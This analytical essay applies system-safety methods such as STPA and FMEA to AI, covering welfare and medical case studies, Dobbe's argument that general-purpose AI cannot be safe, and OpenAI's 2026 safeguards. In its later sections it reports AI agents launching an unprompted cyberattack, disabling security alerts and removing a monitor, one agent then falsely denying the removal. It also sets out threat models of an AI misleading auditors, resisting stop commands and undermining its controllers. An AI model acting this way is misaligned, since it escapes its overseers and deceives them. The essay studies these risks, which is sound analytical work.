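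*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The city describes it in a public register of algorithms, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system the register reveals. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from civil society organisations and two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints. Six of them added missing people, institutions and questions to a map of the system, and the researchers then carried out the STPA.

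In one of the resulting scenarios, Avola uses outdated records and wrongly recommends refusing benefits. The register presents the caseworker as a safeguard, but a caseworker who trusts the tool because it "implements the law" may approve the mistake. When the citizen complains, officials treat the complaint as an isolated case, so nobody notices a pattern or asks the developer for a correction. The scenario is hypothetical, but the researchers found a real weakness in the city's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. When asked about error metrics, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

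In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) used system safety to study an opaque model that a major Dutch city had used to help detect welfare fraud. They identified five types of hazard and asked whether explaining the model's decisions would have reduced each one. Several major hazards would have remained even if the city had used an interpretable model. This result is more useful than another list of hazards because it gives a city a reason not to spend its whole safety budget on explanations.

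### Does the method find more hazards?

These studies show that analysts can apply system safety to AI. The most direct evidence on whether it works better than the alternatives comes from Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*. They applied both STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to the image-generation case. In FMEA, analysts go through a process step by step and consider how each step could fail.

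| Part of the case | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Failure modes (FMEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models in a product | 16 | 14 |
| An artist's use of the product | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence, since the lists are incomplete and their entries differ in kind. Still, the totals don't support the claim that STPA finds more. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words may also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The researchers had not seen this problem discussed before. STPA also found problems in the communication between teams, which FMEA missed. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters.

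The same researcher led both analyses, so what she noticed with one method could have influenced her use of the other. Nobody knew the true list of hazards, so the researchers could only compare their findings with published work. A better test would assign each method to a separate team before a system's launch and later count how many of the system's actual incidents each team had foreseen.

There is no evidence yet that the method prevents harm from AI. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the sepsis model, it was running in the background and doctors were not using its output. The insulin algorithm was still in research. None of these studies compares the harm done by systems with and without a hazard analysis.

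### Ranking hazards without probabilities

FMEA has an answer to a question that STPA leaves open, namely which problem to fix first. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), then multiplies the scores:

Risk priority number = S × O × D

The ranking is crude because an unlikely but catastrophic failure (10 × 2 × 5) gets the same score, 100, as a frequent but minor one (2 × 10 × 5). This partly supports Dobbe's complaint that a single number can hide the situations it is supposed to summarise. He makes the same complaint about the objective functions used to train AI models, and wants designers to spell out dangerous scenarios and add fail-safe mechanisms.

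However, some safety decisions need numbers. The sepsis analysis counts both missed alarms and false alarms as unsafe, but a more sensitive alarm produces fewer of the first and more of the second. Suppose that a missed infection costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the model gives a baby a probability p of having sepsis. If a correct alarm costs nothing, the hospital should sound the alarm when the expected cost of silence is higher:

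p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a missed infection is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when the probability of infection reaches about 2%. STPA cannot supply that figure, but it does show that each false alarm makes doctors less likely to respond to the next, an effect the formula omits. A hospital needs both kinds of analysis. Leveson's lesson allows for both, since it is only that risk "may be" best understood in other ways. The Avola study even treats the absence of error rates as a hazard, because without them outsiders cannot challenge the tool on technical grounds.

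### Who draws the diagram

Dobbe himself raises another objection, that system safety methods "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", because someone has to decide what goes into the model. His answer is to make those choices explicit and to give vulnerable people a say in the design.

His group's own studies only partly follow this advice. Rismani and colleagues list patients and parents as stakeholders in the two medical systems, but they describe consulting only technical experts. Their diagram of the insulin device puts the patient at the bottom, receiving the algorithm's decisions with no direct way to respond. If they had begun their analysis with patients, they might have asked how a patient could refuse a dose.

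De Troya and colleagues went further by inviting the ombudsman's staff and civil society organisations, though no benefit applicants took part. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map. One of them noticed that the map's "only human connection" was the meeting between citizen and caseworker. Another called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with what has happened to the citizen.

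## The argument that general-purpose AI cannot be safe

Dobbe's case studies each examined one system in one setting, such as a hospital ward or a city's welfare office. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do that, because customers will use the model in settings the developer has never considered. Dobbe concludes that nobody can call such a model safe. He made a first version of this argument in November 2023 in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit*, an opinion piece about a meeting of governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park in England. That version covered "frontier models", the most capable models of the time. His 2025 policy brief extended the argument to all general-purpose AI. He wrote the brief in response to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts published a week earlier.

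The argument combines five claims:

1. Safety depends on how software interacts with the people and equipment around it, so nobody can judge it without a context of use.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed context.
3. Nobody can therefore show that such a model is safe.
4. Software is hazardous when nobody understands what it should and should not do, and large AI models are an extreme case.
5. Filters and further training make a model's outputs more reliable, but they supply neither the context nor the understanding.

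### Safe in which context?

Let S(m, c) stand for "model m is safe in context c". If safety depends on context, then "m is safe" is an unfinished sentence, and so is "m is unsafe". Dobbe's policy brief mostly respects this, for example when he writes that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation". His opinion piece does not, because it calls frontier models "unsafe-by-design". That could mean that a model is unsafe in at least one context, which is true of almost any tool. Or it could mean that the model is unsafe in all of them:

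for every context c, not S(m, c)

The lack of a fixed context doesn't imply that general-purpose AI cannot be safe. A student who practises Spanish with a chatbot runs a very different risk from a hospital that lets the same model set insulin doses. By 2025 Dobbe had become more careful, and answered "In some ways, yes" to his own question of whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe.

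A general-purpose model has no single context during training, but it acquires one whenever somebody puts it to use, and an analyst can study that use. It is therefore also misleading to say that such a model has no context. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, already lets a supplier develop a component without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier records its assumptions about the car, and the car maker checks them before using the part. An AI developer could likewise state that its model is suitable only where a person checks each answer. But such a statement is of little use unless the developer can predict how the model will behave when that assumption holds. Dobbe's argument therefore depends mainly on his claim that nobody understands these models well enough.

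### The curse of flexibility

Software isn't limited by the strength of materials, as physical machines are, so designers can keep adding functions until nobody can follow the whole design. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure favours adding another layer of software over redesigning the system. Dobbe, following Leveson, calls this the "curse of flexibility". Leveson holds that the worst problems arise when nobody understands what a program should do, or even what it should not do.

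Dobbe considers generative AI the "epitome" of the curse, and cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that researchers are far from understanding how large models work internally. However, that finding is about how a program works, while Leveson's warning is about what it is for. The purpose of a chess program is clear even though nobody can read its neural network. Readable rules don't prevent the Dutch welfare tool Avola from contributing to a wrongful refusal.

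A hospital can also set a constraint, such as "the model must not send patient records outside the hospital," without knowing how the model works. Because the hospital can't be confident that an opaque model will obey, it has to enforce the constraint elsewhere, for example by giving the model no connection to the internet. Opacity therefore means the rest of the system has to do more to ensure safety, but it doesn't make safety impossible.

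Dobbe is more persuasive about how the industry divides up knowledge. Companies build products on models that other companies trained. The hospital's staff know what could hurt a patient but not how the model behaves, and the developer, who knows more about the model, knows little about the hospital. In the opinion piece, he adds that developers' secrecy makes this worse. A regulator could require developers to disclose more, but that wouldn't make a large model easy to understand.

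### The definitions Dobbe attacks

Dobbe blames part of the confusion on the glossary of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which has no entry for "AI system". The report defines a "system" as a setup that combines AI models with other components, such as interfaces and content filters, to produce an application. It defines an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", with examples including dangerous information, malicious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings.

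He objects that the first definition leaves out the users, and with them remedies such as training, work protocols and bans. The second focuses on what the model produces, although he concedes that its examples of malicious use and high-stakes malfunctions involve more than the model. He also acknowledges that the report defines system safety broadly enough to include organisational structures and human factors, but he complains that the executive summary and recommendations omit this idea, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. The author list of the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes an S. Rismani, presumably the researcher who developed PHASE with Dobbe.

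Dobbe also objects to how the 2025 report treats responsibility. The report describes malfunctions as a source of "unintended harm" and stresses that users may cause such harm without meaning to. He argues that once a fault is known, developers can foresee the harm even if users cannot, so developers should be responsible for preventing it. He is right, and the 2016 agenda's definition of an accident has the same weakness.

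Developers usually try to prevent harmful outputs by filtering them or by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. Dobbe accepts that these techniques can make a model more reliable, and denies only that they can establish safety by themselves. But the distinction between reliability and safety is less sharp when the model has a specified use. In Leveson's terms, a filter that blocks a dangerous command is a controller, and a monitor that alerts a security team is a feedback channel. Both can enforce a safety constraint, provided the rest of the system can cope when they fail.

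### Simpler models and certification

Dobbe's practical advice is more modest than his slogan. He writes that for many safety-critical uses, it may be more logical to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse more easily. This would help because an engineer can list every command a train door's controller may give, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model that writes and runs its own programs.

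The brief doesn't estimate the drawbacks of this advice. A hospital might need a separate model for each task, with its own data, testing and maintenance. For some tasks, such as summarising doctors' notes, a simple model may perform badly. Suppose that out of 100 infections a simple model misses ten and a general-purpose model misses six. A hospital that chooses the simple model accepts four more missed infections to protect against failures that nobody has foreseen. This may be worthwhile, but the hospital would need to compare the two harms to find out, and Dobbe distrusts the probabilities that such a comparison requires.

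In his group's own research, analysts also identified serious hazards in the sepsis model and Avola, although both are simple. A simpler model makes some hazards easier to find, but it doesn't remove those that come from the organisation.

Dobbe also rejects certification and licensing for frontier models. He compares OpenAI to the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive ordered staff to retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative. Nine people died of salmonella poisoning. But the original tests had detected the salmonella correctly, so the scandal is a better argument for independent testing than against certification. Dobbe's stronger, more general objection is that certifying a model gives little information about harms that arise only in a particular use. For the same reason, he expects organisations to need measures beyond the product safety standards in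 the EU's AI Act.

### Do the risks have nothing to do with capabilities?

In the AlgoSoc piece, Dobbe claims that the inherent safety risks of more complex models "have nothing to do with" capabilities, intelligence or an ability to outsmart people. He says that scenarios involving superintelligence have no support outside science fiction. Yet he later promises that system safety will show "where AI capabilities cause unacceptable risks". Taken literally, this conflicts with his first claim. He may have meant only that complex software can be dangerous without being intelligent. That is true, but greater capability could still add dangers of its own.

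Dobbe's own method implies that an AI system's capabilities affect its safety. One of his four conditions for control is that a controller can affect the thing it controls. The more an AI system can do, the more unsafe actions an analyst has to consider.

A harder test of the claim came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI called it the first known autonomous cyberattack by AI and later discovered several similar incidents. The attack required models that could break into computers, so the risk clearly depended partly on capabilities. It also depended on OpenAI's test environment, which failed to contain the models.

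In October, OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had weakened the monitoring of their own work. One agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send messages. The other removed a program's monitor to make the program match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The cases arose in internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe (Reuters, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

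The models misjudged what their instructions allowed, and one gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The organisation contributed by giving both agents enough access to change the monitoring. If the organisation had limited that access to the security team, the same misjudgement would probably have done no harm. Neither case is evidence of superintelligence, and it is unclear whether the false denial was an attempt to deceive.

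The second case also supports Dobbe's criticism of defining safety by outputs. Coding agents routinely delete code, but this deletion was dangerous because the code was a monitor. A filter without access to the surrounding program could easily have missed that.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, linked growing risks to "increasingly capable AI systems". It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI may benefit from presenting its products as powerful, so its statements alone would be weak evidence. But it also announced a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. These were costly steps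 for a company to take merely to advertise.

Most of its remedies nevertheless concern the model's surroundings, as Dobbe would recommend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The Hugging Face attack had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

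OpenAI's *Control Room* describes another measure, a central system for stopping models. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts output if the system itself goes down, which is a fail-safe in the traditional engineering sense. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody or something decides to intervene, so a fast stop doesn't help if an agent has disabled the alert that would prompt that decision.

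OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This partly answers the peanut comparison, since OpenAI is no longer the only judge of its own tests. The arrangement includes procedures for disputes and for publishing results, but its value will depend on what happens when an assessor finds a serious problem.

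OpenAI comes close to agreeing with Dobbe on one point. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Dobbe would call this the curse of flexibility. OpenAI wants to improve its evidence while development continues, whereas Dobbe sees the problem as a reason to use something simpler.

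### One method on both sides

Some researchers use system safety to shift attention away from extreme scenarios. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model distinguishes between two groups. Kroll and colleagues argue that good scores show only that a component performs well, even if that component is a large general-purpose model. Such a model combines many components, inputs and human decisions, though it may look like one part.

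One of their examples is a health-care model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure introduced it.

Kroll and colleagues agree with Dobbe about advanced AI. They refuse to treat AI as a catastrophe in itself or to discuss the dangers of technology that does not yet exist, especially when this distracts from how parts of existing systems interact to create risk. They also accuse the community concerned with the dangers of advanced AI of ignoring the lessons of safety science. This is a fair criticism of some work, but it is too broad, because other researchers have applied Leveson's method to these dangers.

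In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed a hypothetical AI company that lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness work on its confidential research. The aim was to prevent the theft of that research. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, such as a security team without the authority to stop the agent when research managers object. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. STPA can therefore account for an AI outsmarting a person, a possibility Dobbe dismissed in 2023.

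Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes. His comparison is also a weak test, because the safety argument he started from was not meant to be exhaustive. He cites more practical evidence from Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that the method can be applied with modest effort, but the work at Google concerned service reliability rather than an AI agent.

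Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, studied how people might lose control of an AI system. They analysed a simple loop in which a person supervises a process containing an AI model, and asked how each part could fail. For instance, the person may process information too slowly, or regulators may not have set any safety constraints for the person to enforce. In one scenario, an AI with its own goals obeys a command to stop only if stopping doesn't interfere with them. From this analysis, they developed a set of prompts that analysts can use to look for hazards in their own systems.

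Barrett and colleagues' study leaves out alignment (the problem of giving an AI the intended goals), groups of interacting agents, and systems that modify their own training. It also mostly leaves out the management and regulation above the person in the loop. Dobbe's omissions are nearly the opposite, since he emphasises institutions and says little about a model that resists control.

### When a component can act on its controllers

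A 2026 essay that shares its main title with Leveson's textbook, *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that a capable AI could "act back" on every level of the hierarchy meant to control it, which may be a new problem. The AI could compromise a company's monitoring, influence regulators through lobbying, or mislead the public. Automating research could also weaken oversight without any hostile act, because there would be fewer human researchers who could blow the whistle. The author, who modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, expects loss of control to develop through a series of such setbacks, each of which makes the next more likely.

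This is somewhat difficult for STPA, which looks for unsafe commands only within the control structure that an analyst has drawn. Unlike a train door, which cannot remove the sensor that reports on it, one of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor. An analyst who foresees this can add the agent's access to the monitoring code to her diagram, list the removal of the monitor as an unsafe action, and require the company to block that access. It is harder to handle a route that nobody has thought to draw, such as one from a test environment into another company's computers. PHASE includes a scenario in which capabilities change faster than safeguards, but the difficulty here is greater, because an agent pursuing a goal may look for another route after the company blocks the first.

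Security engineers face the same problem with human attackers, and Leveson's definition of a hazard suggests a similar approach, because analysts who use it already assume the worst about conditions they cannot control. If they can't rely on an agent's intentions, they can assume that it will do the worst it is able to do, and design the safeguards accordingly. But they then have to measure the agent's capabilities to know what it is able to do.

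Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would work for AI that surpasses human abilities in general. Some future systems might be uncontrollable, and no diagram of their controls would then describe controls that work. They suggest that the analysis could still be useful, because it might show designers that they should not build the system.
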